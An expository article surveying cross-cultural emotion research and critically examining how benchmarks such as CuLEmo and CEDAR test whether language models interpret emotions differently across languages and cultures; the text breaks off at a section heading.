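# How large language models interpret emotion across cultures and languages

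## How emotions differ between cultures, and what a model could learn of it

Large language models are computer programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people bring those chatbots many emotional situations, such as a quarrel with a sister or a curt message from a manager. A useful reply depends on emotion interpretation, which means identifying the emotion a situation evokes in a person. Psychologists have found over several decades that this emotion varies between cultures, a good deal in some respects and hardly at all in others. Computer scientists now ask whether the models have learned this variation from their training text and whether they use it.

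When a child of two and a half breaks a rule at home, Taiwanese parents tend to use the occasion to teach shame, according to *Cultural regulation of emotion* (De Leersnyder, Boiger and Mesquita, 2013), a review of research on how cultures shape feeling. In the homes Fung observed, parent and child discussed a shameful episode about three times an hour, mostly playfully, so that the child would learn right from wrong. Parents in the dangerous lower-class Baltimore neighbourhoods that Miller and colleagues studied rarely mentioned the broken rule, and played it down when they did, to toughen the child. "Ashamed" is therefore a good guess at what the Taiwanese parents want their child to feel, but a poor one for the Baltimore parents. The two groups differ in their *affective norms*, meaning what members of a group commonly feel, or think it right to feel or show, in a given situation.

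### The parts of an emotion that can vary

Culture can affect an emotion at several points, starting before it is felt, with appraisal, a person's judgement of what an event means. If Mary takes John's rudeness as a violation of her rights, she gets angry; if she attributes it to the pressure he is under, she may not. The anthropologist Jean Briggs lived among the Utku Inuit and found that adults there rarely expressed anger. De Leersnyder and colleagues think that suppressing anger explains only a little of this. The Utku avoided frustrating one another and were slow to interpret anyone's conduct as frustrating, so they had few occasions to get angry. They were still capable of anger, since they sometimes hit their dogs and eventually became very angry with Briggs after she disturbed the group's harmony.

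People also do not always show what they feel. In an experiment by Ekman and Friesen, Japanese students watching a disturbing film showed fewer negative emotions than European Americans did when another person was in the room, but not when they watched alone. Psychologists explain such results by display rules, which are people's beliefs about which emotions they should show in which company. A program that learns from text has difficulty separating feeling from display, because writing about a feeling is a way of displaying it.

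Emotion words also differ between languages in use and meaning. The dictionary translation of "frustrated" in Chinese is 沮丧 (*jǔsàng*), but a Chinese speaker may well choose another phrase where an English speaker would say "I feel frustrated", as Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*. European languages differ too. English "frustration" is close to anger, which goes with confronting someone, while its Spanish and French counterparts are closer to sadness and withdrawal. The linguists Soriano and Ogarkova made this comparison, and *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) builds on it. A researcher who translates a list of emotion labels from English into Spanish may therefore change the question without noticing.

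People from different cultures also differ in how they interpret other people's emotions, which is the task a language model performs. Uchida, Townsend and colleagues (2009) showed people pictures of athletes. Japanese participants inferred more emotions when the athlete stood with teammates, while American participants inferred more when the athlete stood alone.

### Valence and arousal

To compare emotions across languages without relying on any one language's words, psychologists often describe them by valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. James Russell proposed in 1980 that emotions form a circle around these two axes. The circle can be drawn as a clock face, with pleasant emotions on the right, unpleasant ones on the left, activated ones at the top and calm ones at the bottom. "Happy" is then at three o'clock and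 "sad" at nine. "Excited" is at the upper right, "calm" at the lower right, "fearful" at the upper left and "dull" at the lower left. At twelve o'clock is arousal that is neither strongly pleasant nor strongly unpleasant, and at six is its opposite, idleness.

The circle captures only how pleasant and how activated an emotion is. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, so they land close together, though anger moves people to attack and fear moves them to flee. The circle also doesn't distinguish pride in one's own success from warmth toward a friend if both are equally pleasant and activated. Some of the best-documented cultural differences concern pleasantness or activation, while others involve distinctions the circle doesn't capture.

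### What people want to feel

The main finding along the circle concerns *ideal affect*, the states people would like to feel. *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006) reports two studies, one comparing European Americans with East Asian Americans and the other comparing European Americans with Chinese Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they actually felt various states over a typical week, then how much they would ideally like to feel them. European Americans valued excitement and other activated pleasant states more than the Hong Kong Chinese did, and valued calm less. The groups did not differ significantly in how excited or calm they reported actually feeling.

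The proposed explanation is that cultures have different ideas of the self. American culture encourages people to influence their surroundings, and excitement prepares them to act. East Asian cultures instead encourage people to adjust to others, and being calm makes it easier to pay attention to their surroundings.

Nearly twenty years later, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale. It pooled individual answers from 31,034 people in 124 datasets collected between 2002 and 2023. European Americans still valued excitement more than East Asians did (d = 0.32, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals). They now also valued calm slightly more than East Asians did (d = 0.15), contrary to the earlier finding, and had come to value it more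 over the years. The widest gap the paper reports for any single type of feeling was in low-energy unpleasant states such as dullness. Hardly anyone wants these, but East Asians were less averse to them (d = 0.51).

Tests of a model need to account for changing norms, because a model that learned the 2006 result from psychology textbooks could repeat a difference that has since reversed. They also need to account for how modest the gaps are. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, d = 0.32 means that a randomly chosen European American values excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian in about 59 pairings out of 100. Even a norm that describes a group well is therefore a poor guide to what any one member values.

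Ideal affect is also closely related to, but distinct from, what people think it is right to feel. Someone can want to feel excitement and still consider it out of place at a board meeting.

### Emotions that bind and emotions that set apart

The distinction between engaging and disengaging emotions cuts across the circle. Engaging emotions tie a person to others and can be pleasant, like friendly feelings, or unpleasant, like guilt. Disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, assert the self. In *Cultural affordances and emotional experience*, Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa (2006) expected Japanese life to foster engaging emotions and North American life to foster disengaging ones. In one of their two studies, Japanese and American participants recalled the most emotional episode of each day for 14 days and rated how strongly they had felt each of 27 emotions during it.

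The researchers report in their summary that Japanese participants felt engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while Americans showed the opposite tendency. *Chapter 3*, a Penn State textbook account, splits the diary results by valence and reports that the predicted pattern held only for pleasant emotions. Both groups felt unpleasant disengaging emotions (anger, frustration, sulkiness) more strongly than guilt or shame, and the difference was larger among Americans.

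Accounts of the research also disagree about whether engaging emotions are more intense in Japan than in the United States. De Leersnyder and colleagues, drawing on the diary and an earlier questionnaire study, write that these emotions were both more frequent and more intense in Japan. Penn State reports no difference in their intensity, only stronger disengaging emotions among Americans. Both accounts support a difference in profile, meaning which kind of emotion outweighs the other within a country and by how much. Asking a model to reproduce that profile is safer than asking it to rank countries by how guilty or friendly their people feel.

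The profile is also related to well-being. In the Japanese group, general good feeling was more closely associated with friendly and similar feelings than with pride, while Americans tended to show the opposite pattern.

Latin American cultures do not fit on a single line between East and West. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Salvador and colleagues in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated emotions in four everyday situations on a scale from 1 to 6. Overall, the Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more than disengaging ones and the European Americans did the opposite, which resembles the contrast with Japan. But the Latin Americans were also the more expressive group. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, a study of Japan and Brazil, likewise describes people in Latin American settings as valuing excitement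 over calm, because they maintain relationships through lively warmth. A model that placed cultures on a single scale from "individualist and excited" to "collectivist and calm" would get Mexico and Chile wrong.

### What the world's vocabularies share

Questionnaires reach a handful of countries at a time, and most of those are industrial. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) instead compares vocabularies across 2,474 languages from 20 language families. It uses *colexification*, in which one word expresses two concepts. English "funny" means both "humorous" and "odd" (an example from *From Text to Thought*), and Russian *ruka* means both "arm" and "hand". Languages tend to colexify concepts that their speakers find similar. Persian uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret, whereas a dialect of Dargwa, a language of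 the Caucasus, uses *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as more like regret, and Dargwa speakers may think of it as more like anxiety.

The researchers built a network of 24 emotion concepts for each language family, linking two concepts if a language used one word for both and weighting each link by how many languages did so. An algorithm then found clusters of tightly linked concepts, and the researchers compared the clusters between families using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when two groupings agree no better than chance and approaches 1 when they agree closely. The average for emotions was 0.09. Since inconsistent dictionaries could have produced such a low figure, they ran the same comparison on colour words and got 0.35. Keeping only the clusters that matched better than chance raised the figures to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for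 colours, but emotions still matched much less closely.

"Anxiety" is closely related to "fear" in the Tai-Kadai languages, but closer to "grief" and "regret" in the Austroasiatic languages. Some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love. Language families that are geographically close had more similar clusters of emotion concepts, as one would expect if people acquire these concepts from parents and neighbours.

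Yet Jackson and colleagues also found similarities across language families. They tested how well six properties, among them dominance, certainty and sociality, predicted which concepts would cluster together. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and arousal was the best in the other six. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom shared a cluster in any family. So the two axes of Russell's circle are common across language families, though the finer divisions within it vary. This evidence concerns words, and someone whose language has one word for grief and regret may still tell the two apart.

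### Universal emotions or cultural ones

An old dispute underlies these studies. One tradition, which goes back to Darwin and is now best known through the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that evolution gave all humans a small set of basic emotions such as anger, fear and sadness. On this view, cultures differ in what triggers these emotions and in how openly people show them. An early study in this tradition found that people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea matched posed faces to emotional situations about as often as North Americans did.

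For the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), the largest survey of its kind, Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott asked people in 37 countries about times they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Their 1994 analysis found that each emotion had its own profile of feelings, bodily symptoms and expression, which was largely the same across countries. They also found important cultural differences in what sets emotions off and how people regulate them. The design favors finding similarities, though, because participants were given the name of an emotion and supplied an event to fit it. The survey therefore shows that people in all these countries can report a time when they felt guilty, but not that the same events make them feel guilty.

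Constructionists hold that "anger" is a category people learn from those around them to make sense of changes in their bodies, not something ready-made in the brain. Batja Mesquita, one of the psychologists behind the Japanese diary study, argues in her 2022 book *Between Us* that Western psychology has mistaken its own idea of emotion for a universal one. Naked Capitalism's *Book Review* (2022) sets out her two models. "MINE" emotions are mental, inside the person and essentialist, meaning that each has a fixed inner nature. "OURS" emotions take place between people and are outside the person, relational and situated. She says that most non-Western cultures understand emotions as "OURS".

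Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Jackson and colleagues observe that studies that train participants first and make them choose from a fixed list have found universal recognition, while studies with fewer constraints have found more variety. What researchers show people may also matter. *Nencki Affective Picture System* found no differences in valence, arousal or basic emotions between 40 Iranians and 39 Europeans who rated 170 photographs. *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions* found considerable differences between Hong Kong Chinese and Dutch students on all six measures, including how pleasant, arousing and socially approved they rated each emotion. Photographs may call up more similar reactions across cultures than the idea of an emotion such as "pride" does. The photograph study was also small enough, with about 40 people in each group, that it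 would usually miss a gap as large as the one in the wish for excitement.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Tsai (2013), in *The cultural shaping of emotion*, writes that most scholars now accept both similarities and differences in every facet of emotion. Mesquita, as a co-author of the 2013 review, acknowledges impressive similarities in people's *potential* for emotions, and she too uses the example of the Utku and their dogs. The camps still disagree about whether all cultures share the same emotion categories, which affects what a language model has to learn. If they do, a model can use one list of labels everywhere and needs to learn only which events lead to which label in each place. If they don't, the list reflects a particular culture's categories, and a model could score well on it and still misread people from other cultures.

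### What a model could pick up from text

A language model starts with no knowledge of emotion and learns from billions of passages of text. It sees each passage with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and training then adjusts its internal numbers to make the true continuation slightly more likely. Companies train it further on sample answers and on people's judgements of its replies. A model can learn some affective norms without being told about them. Suppose that people writing in Japanese often follow an account of praise at work with words of indebtedness, while people writing in English often follow it with words of pride. A model that has learned this difference will predict both kinds of text better. Its training text may also state norms directly, in travel guides or in the psychology papers described above.

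Text still has gaps, because people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted. A group that arranges its life so that anger rarely arises will also leave few descriptions of anger for a model to learn from. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that training text comes disproportionately from English-speaking and Western sources.

Researchers call a language *high-resource* if there is a lot of digital text in it for training models, and *low-resource* if there is little. Havaldar and colleagues count English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese as high-resource. Amharic is low-resource even though tens of millions of people speak it. The mix of languages in a model's training data also depends on who built the model. Ries and colleagues point out that the Chinese model Qwen3 learned from a substantial amount of Mandarin, while Ministral 3, from the French company Mistral, leans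 toward European languages.

Having a lot of text in a language does not amount to knowing a culture, because languages, countries and cultures divide people differently. *Agreement on emotion labels' frequency in eight Spanish linguistic areas* (Delgado, Prieto and Burin, 2020) counted 100 emotion words separately for Spain, Mexico and Central America, the Andes, the United States and four other areas to see whether usage agreed. Cultures also differ within a country. In *Feeling Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, Han Chinese reported more mixed emotions about a pleasant event than Mongolian Chinese did. Migrants can belong to more than one culture. The Chinese Americans in the 2006 study of ideal affect valued excitement as much as European Americans did, and valued calm more than either of the other groups. De Leersnyder and colleagues report that the emotions of Korean immigrants in the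 United States and Turkish immigrants in Belgium resembled those of their hosts more the longer they had lived there. Even the toddler's parents in Baltimore represent certain hard neighbourhoods of one city, not Americans in general. Most tests of models nevertheless use a language or a country as a proxy for a culture, because these are easy to specify in a prompt.

### Encoded, used unprompted, used when told

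The claim that a model knows emotions differ between cultures can have three meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Saying that a model has learned a cultural difference in emotion can mean that the difference is *encoded*. A model represents each word or sentence as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar meanings get similar lists. If the numbers for English "frustrated" are close to those for "angry", while the numbers for Spanish *frustrado* are closer to those for "discouraged", the model has encoded the contrast that Soriano and Ogarkova describe. Researchers can check this by measuring these distances, or by training a small predictor, called a probe, to predict a property such as valence from the numbers. Neither method shows that the encoded difference affects what the model writes.

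It can mean that the model *uses the difference unprompted*. When somebody describes the toddler's misdeed in Chinese, or mentions in passing that the family lives in Taipei, the model's interpretation shifts toward shame even though nobody asked for a Taiwanese perspective. Ordinary users depend on this, since few people start by stating their culture when they ask for advice.

It can also mean that the model *uses the difference when told*. The prompt names a country, as in "You live in Japan", and the answer changes in the direction that studies of Japanese people would predict. Success shows that the model has knowledge it can use. If the model succeeds with the cue but fails without it, adding one sentence to the prompt may be enough to fix the problem. If it fails even with the cue, the cause may be missing knowledge, poor understanding of the language, or a habit from later training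 that overrides what the model learned from text. Each cause needs a different remedy.

A model can also seem more accurate than it is when it is told a person's nationality. A program that answered "calm" for every Japanese person and "excited" for every American would match the direction of the difference that the 2006 study found, but its answers would show no overlap between the two populations, whereas the surveys found that they overlap almost entirely.

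## How the tests are made and what their scores can show

Most of the evidence about models and affective norms comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, here the emotions that native speakers chose. A model's accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. An accuracy of 60% can be good or poor, depending on how the native speakers' answers were distributed and how much the speakers agreed. Two benchmarks, CuLEmo and CEDAR, supply much of the evidence on culture, and they were made in quite different ways.

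### CuLEmo: the same 400 questions in six countries

*CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) put 400 questions to people in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico. The questions cover situations such as leaving a restaurant without tipping the waiter, a guest keeping his shoes on, accepting a gift with one hand, and a priest drinking alcohol. The researchers wrote some of the questions, found some online and generated others with language models. None contains an emotion word, so a model cannot answer by spotting "angry" in the text.

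CuLEmo's questions were first written in English. The researchers translated them into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish with Google Translate and had native speakers check the translations, which for Amharic meant correcting gender and expressions of time. The questions were labeled only after this step, and people in India labeled the Hindi ones. Older multilingual datasets were often made by translating English texts that already had labels and keeping those labels, so their Hindi labels reflected the judgments of English speakers.

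At least five native speakers in each country answered every question, choosing from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and "neutral". An answer counted as correct if at least three of the five gave it. Otherwise, two more people answered. Most of these people worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The site had too few Amharic speakers, so the researchers recruited those locally. The guidelines put shame under guilt, so the benchmark cannot separate people who would feel ashamed from people who would feel guilty.

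Four hundred questions is a modest number, and some overlap. Among the 40 examples Belay and colleagues print, a question about bargaining over prices appears twice, and one about a young dog running up appears in two nearly identical wordings.

### CEDAR: scenes chosen because they divide people

In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) set out to collect only situations that people in different cultures interpret differently. One item in their benchmark, CEDAR, is a picture of white lanterns with a question about how the person standing near them feels. Dai and colleagues give "sadness" as the right answer in Chinese and Japanese, because people in East Asia associate white lanterns with funerals, and "contentment" in Arabic, English, Hindi, Spanish and Swahili. A model that gives the same answer in every language will get at least two of the seven wrong.

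To find many such cases, the researchers started from existing collections of customs and moral judgements, including one on daily life in Arab countries and one on ethics in Japan. OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 turned each entry into a very short story with a question about what someone in it felt, leaving out any place or nationality. This produced about 42,000 candidates. Meta's model Llama 3.3 then rewrote the stories to address the reader as "you" and deleted phrases that gave the feeling away, such as "sparking a mix of excitement". The researchers checked 100 stories by hand and found that the deletion had worked in 93.

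Next, the researchers had three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5) guess the emotion in each story once per language, and told them to answer as a native speaker of that language. They threw out stories on which the three models gave three different answers, because those stories seemed ambiguous. They also threw out stories for which the majority guess was the same in every language, which left about 7,000.

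The last filter used Russell's circle, which the valence and arousal axes divide into four quadrants. Dai and colleagues grouped similar stories and kept the one from each group whose guessed emotions were spread most widely across the quadrants. Sadness and contentment are both calm, but sadness is unpleasant and contentment is pleasant, so the guesses for the lantern scene fall in different quadrants. The filter left 1,166 stories, under 3% of the candidates. A similar procedure produced 400 picture items like the lantern scene. In all of them, adding the picture changed GPT-4.5's answer.

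CEDAR contains 10,962 items across seven languages. GPT-4.5 translated the English items into the other six languages, and native speakers checked the translations. At least five native speakers per language then labeled the items, choosing among 14 emotions. As in CuLEmo, the majority's choice became the correct answer, with two extra annotators added when there was no majority. The models' guesses affected which items were included but not which answers counted as correct.

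Anger and fear share a quadrant, so selecting by quadrant would have missed the disagreement over a scene that made people angry in one country and afraid in another. It would have counted a split between happiness and contentment, which fall in different quadrants. The human labels were also less divided on some items than the design suggests. For a story about secretly playing games at work, speakers of six languages chose amusement and Japanese speakers chose embarrassment. For a picture of someone called to serve at a courthouse, the label was "awe" in six languages and "fear" in Spanish. A model that ignored culture could still get six out of seven right on either item.

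### Whose feeling the question is about

CuLEmo's annotators say how they would feel in a situation, such as leaving a restaurant without tipping. A model has never been in such a situation, so its answer can only be a prediction of what somebody would say. Belay and colleagues therefore ran the test with and without a country cue, a statement such as "You live in Mexico". Without the cue, the question doesn't specify whose feelings the model should predict.

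Other items are about a character's feelings. In one of CEDAR's picture items, a teacher is about to meet a student about the student's behaviour. The correct answer for the teacher's feeling is sympathy in the Hindi, Chinese, English and Spanish keys, but fear in the Japanese key. That may mean Japanese speakers would be afraid in the teacher's place, or that they assume teachers are afraid. CEDAR's stories mostly address the reader directly instead, so a single CEDAR score combines what people would feel with what they infer about others.

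*GoEmotions* (2020), a widely used English dataset, asked raters to identify the emotion the writer of a text expressed. *Emotion Ratings* (2021) asked annotators to judge from their own point of view whether a sentence was emotional, and attributed some of their disagreement to that wording. Asking about the writer reduces the influence of a reader's own history on the answer. CuLEmo's questions are therefore better suited to finding cultural differences, but the answers also reflect more purely personal ones.

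Another type of test prompts the model to take on an identity, called a persona. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) assigned six models 15 nationalities in turn and tested them on accounts from ISEAR, the 37-country survey of emotional events. This type of test shows only what a model does when told which culture is meant.

The wording of a test's prompts can also differ slightly between languages. CuLEmo's English prompt asks for the best-fitting emotion, while the Spanish one asks for the emotion "you feel most often". The English prompt offers "neutral" as an answer, but the Hindi one offers *sāmānya*, which means "normal" or "ordinary". Someone can be annoyed by a late guest and still call the situation ordinary. When a model's accuracy changes with the language of the prompt, these differences in wording may account for some of the change.

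### A program that always answers "neutral"

In Germany, 87% of the CuLEmo labels are "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would score 87%. The best model that Belay and colleagues tested, the small French model Ministral-8B, scored 72%. The table shows the same comparison for the other two countries for which the paper gives the share of neutral labels. The model scores come from prompts that named the country.

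| Country | Always answering "neutral" | Best model | Model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 87% | 72% | −15 points |
| United Arab Emirates | 58% | 61% | +3 points |
| United States | 50.5% | 65% | +14.5 points |

The advantage in the Emirates is too small to mean much. With 400 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about five points, and only three of the eleven models beat the "neutral" program there. In the United States nine of the eleven did, most by more than five points. The American result is therefore evidence that models have learned something about how Americans react. The German result is not evidence of this for Germans, even though it includes the highest accuracy in the benchmark.

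Belay and colleagues interpret the 72% as a sign that models represent German culture comparatively well. A simpler explanation is that Ministral-8B answers "neutral" more often than the other models do. It also scored highest in the Emirates and the United States, where at least half the labels are neutral, but scored below GPT-4 in Ethiopia and Mexico. The paper doesn't report how often each model chose each label, which would show which explanation is right.

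The German labels are still useful for judging the models. Claude 3 Opus scored 32% with the German prompt, and 87% of the answers in the key are "neutral". So for at least 55 of every 100 questions in the test, the German majority said they would feel nothing in particular and the model did not answer "neutral". If the labels are sound, these are real errors, and a user might notice that the chatbot often assumes hurt feelings where there are none. Many of the questions describe acts that break rules that hardly exist in Germany, such as handing over money with the left hand, so one would expect Germans to be indifferent.

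It is less certain that the labels are sound. Belay and colleagues selected Mechanical Turk annotators by location, assuming that people living in a country are natives or have adopted its culture. That assumption is weak for the Emirates, where most residents come from abroad. "Neutral" is also the easiest answer for someone hurrying through paid tasks or puzzled by the question. One English item concerns being "expected to wash other legs", presumably a reference to a foot-washing custom, and an American could reasonably not know what to feel about it. The researchers did require at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, which should have kept out the most careless workers.

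CEDAR has a much smaller problem of this kind, because it has no neutral option and spreads its labels over 14 emotions. The best score a program could get by giving every story the same answer ranges from 17% in Hindi (always "relief") to 28% in Japanese (always "embarrassment"). Most models score higher. The difference still matters when comparing languages, because a model that leaned toward "embarrassment" would gain more in Japanese than in Hindi.

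### Why the ceiling differs between languages

Disagreement among people also lowers the highest score a model can expect on a benchmark. Suppose that a certain remark would anger 90% of people in one country, while in another it would anger 60% and sadden the other 40%. If the answer key uses the majority view of five people picked at random, the answer will be "anger" about 99% of the time in the first country but only about 68% of the time in the second, where it will otherwise be "sadness". A model that knew both populations perfectly would answer "anger" every time, so on many questions like this one it would score about 99% in the first country and 68% in the second. Someone comparing the scores might conclude that the model understood the second culture poorly.

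People disagree a great deal about emotions in text, even within one language. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), five readers labelled each post from the social network Vent. On average, 1.81 of the five chose the most popular specific emotion, while 2.95 agreed on its broader category. In *GoEmotions*, which offered 27 emotions, at least three raters agreed on a label for only 31% of the texts. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) had three demographically similar readers, all women in their mid-twenties, label the sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and they also disagreed substantially.

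Belay and colleagues report how often the majority labels of two countries match, but not how often annotators within a country agreed with one another. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the models' low accuracy for India reflects disagreement among Indian annotators, and comparisons between countries are hard to interpret. A second panel of Indians might have differed from the first on many questions, so the 29% match between German and Indian labels may not show a wide cultural gap. High agreement can also mislead when both countries use one label often. German and Emirati labels match on about 55% of the questions, among the highest rates for any pair, but 87% of the German labels and 58% of the Emirati labels are "neutral". Both would be "neutral" on about half the questions even if the labels were shuffled at random.

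For CEDAR, Dai and colleagues had two additional native speakers per language label a random 100 stories and 70 picture items, and compared their answers with the key. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranges from 0.79 in Arabic to 0.93 in Spanish for the stories. It is lower for the picture items in every language, between 0.69 and 0.77, so people may share some of the models' extra difficulty with pictures.

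Their second measure, F1, also has a maximum of 1. It combines how often a label is right when someone uses it with how often people use it where it belongs. For the stories, F1 is 0.65 in Hindi, 0.67 in Arabic, 0.71 in Chinese, 0.75 in Japanese, and about 0.81 in English, Spanish and Swahili. Lower agreement between people could explain part of any shortfall in Hindi or Arabic, but it cannot explain low scores in Swahili, where people agreed about as well as in English. These figures are rough because they come from two people and 100 stories per language, and some of the rarer emotions will have come up only once or twice.

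Majority voting also hides disagreement among annotators. Of CEDAR's 8,162 labelled stories (1,166 in each of seven languages), 6,477 (79%) have a valid minority label. If each of five annotators independently matched the majority with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 73% to produce this much disagreement. A typical native speaker would then get about a quarter of the answers "wrong". When Dai and colleagues scored four models more leniently, taking the two most common labels into account, the gaps between languages largely remained.

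### What the construction builds into the scores

CuLEmo selects people by country and CEDAR by native language, which can produce different answer keys for what seems to be the same group. CuLEmo's Spanish answers come from Mexico. CEDAR's come from native Spanish speakers, who might live in Mexico City or Madrid, and the benchmark combines them into one answer. English speakers also differ by country. The raters for *GoEmotions* were all native English speakers from India, so a model that reproduces its labels has learned how a group of Indians interpret English text, rather than an American norm.

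Both benchmarks also passed through English. The Japanese ethics collection behind some of CEDAR's items was translated into English, GPT-4.5 turned it into stories without place names, and the selected stories were translated back into Japanese. Native speakers who checked 100 translated items rated them 9.16 out of 10 for preserving the details and 9.36 for fluency. These ratings suggest that the second translation was good, but they compare it with the English stories, so they can't show whether details were lost before that. A story without place names also gives a model less information than a real user's message would, since the language may be the only sign of which culture is meant.

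CEDAR's use of models to choose its items creates a bias that is harder to assess. If the three models wrongly predicted the same reaction everywhere, the story was dropped, so the benchmark probably underrepresents cultural differences that none of them had learned. That makes it easier than a fair sample of cultural differences would be. But stories were kept when the models predicted a difference, even an exaggerated or stereotyped one that the human annotators then did not confirm. Those items lower the scores of models with the same stereotypes. Two of the three filtering models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the 17 that Dai and colleagues tested, and it is unclear whether the filter raised or lowered their scores.

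The selection also limits what a low score can show. The best average score on CEDAR's stories is about 47%, but these stories are a small fraction of the original 42,000, chosen because they seemed likely to divide people. The score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model misreads ordinary quarrels or compliments.

### An audit that undid its own ranking

Some researchers ask native speakers to rate models' output instead of scoring it against an answer key. This is appealing for languages with few labelled texts. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark of this kind in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight models summed up the emotion of 17,100 sentences in Bangla, English and Hindi, using one to five emojis for each. Three fluent Bangla speakers then rated all eight models' emojis for 290 of the Bangla sentences from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 judgements in total.

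The first analysis ranked Google's open model Gemma 3 highest and Grok 4 Fast lowest. The usual statistical test found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but that result applies only to the three raters in the study. Sadab and Sakhawat wanted to know what Bangla speakers in general would prefer, so they compared the differences between models with how much the raters disagreed about the models. The ratio was 0.59, when chance alone would produce about 1, and none of the differences remained significant.

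The three raters scored very differently. Their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and differences between raters accounted for 22.1% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 0.7% for differences between models. Claude 3 Haiku moved from third place to first when the researchers left out one rater, and to last when they left out another. The researchers had first described the raters' agreement as low but positive because the correlations between their ratings were about 0.17. However, a correlation is unaffected by one rater consistently scoring higher than another. Krippendorff's alpha, which takes such differences into account, was 0.014, which is indistinguishable from chance.

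The higher-rated models mostly used more emojis, which casts doubt on another early finding, that smaller models did better than larger ones. Each additional emoji added about 0.16 points to a rating, and the best and worst models differed by only 0.34 points, a little more than the effect of two emojis. When the researchers compared only answers that used the same number of emojis for the same sentence, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first.

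Findings that didn't involve the raters also weakened:

- One company's embeddings had seemed to align the three languages unusually well. But the sentences in the three languages were not translations of one another, so the comparison could not show alignment, and the same embeddings were the worst of the five sets tested at distinguishing emotions.
- Bangla had seemed expensive to process. It costs about twice as much as English per written character, but less than English per byte of stored text.
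- The team had warned that the same sentence could end up in both the training and the test data of an emotion predictor. This does happen, and it raised scores by 3.1 points and changed which model came first.

Collecting more sentences would not have rescued the ranking. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate its reliability, G, with a standard formula, which in simplified notation is

G = m / (m + d/r + s/n + e/(r × n))

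Here m is the variance between models, d the variance from raters disagreeing about the models, s the variance from models doing better on some sentences than others, and e the remaining noise. There are r raters and n sentences. As n grows, the last two terms shrink toward zero but d/r stays the same. With three raters, G was 0.34 and could not reach the conventional threshold of 0.8 however many sentences they rated. Reaching it with the existing 290 sentences would take 27 raters.

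The researchers instead measured how well a small predictor could recover a sentence's labelled emotion from a model's emojis alone. Predictors trained on one language scored 0.25 lower in F1 on average when tested on another, even though nearly all the same emojis occurred in both. They conclude that, in the models' output, the same emojis mean different things in different languages. Some of the drop may instead come from the texts, since the three collections cover different subjects and people labelled them differently.

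The audit covers one benchmark and three university-educated raters of similar age, so its results do not apply directly to CuLEmo or CEDAR. Annotators for those two benchmarks chose an emotion without seeing any model's answer, so their generosity or taste for long answers could not favour one model. The problem of too few people still applies. Belay and colleagues state how many annotators answered each question, but not how many different people answered for each country. If a small group labelled most of the German questions, the 87% may partly reflect that group's habits, and asking the same people another thousand questions would not reveal this.

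## Accuracy in English and Spanish compared with Asian languages and Swahili

Dai and colleagues tested 17 models on CEDAR, ranging in size from eight billion parameters to a trillion for the Chinese model Kimi K2. Each model read the stories in one language at a time, with instructions in the same language, and picked which of 14 emotions best matched the situation. The instructions named no country, so the language of the story was the only clue. The scores therefore show whether a model takes cultural differences into account without being prompted to. The table gives the percentage of stories that each of five models got right.

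| Model | English | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 53 | 51 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 45 | 47 | 47 | 40 | 43 | 50 |
| Kimi K2 | 57 | 50 | 46 | 44 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 34 | 44 | 50 | 48 | 30 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 | 42 | 37 | 39 | 34 | 28 | 18 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that models do consistently better in high-resource languages such as English and Spanish, and notably worse in Asian languages such as Chinese and Japanese and in low-resource languages such as Swahili. They take the gap as a sign that models have not adequately encoded non-Western emotional norms.

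The evidence of higher accuracy is strong for English but weaker for Spanish. On the stories, 15 of the 17 models scored highest in English, and the two exceptions, InternVL3.5-38B and Aya-101, scored poorly overall.

### Spanish, Hindi and Arabic

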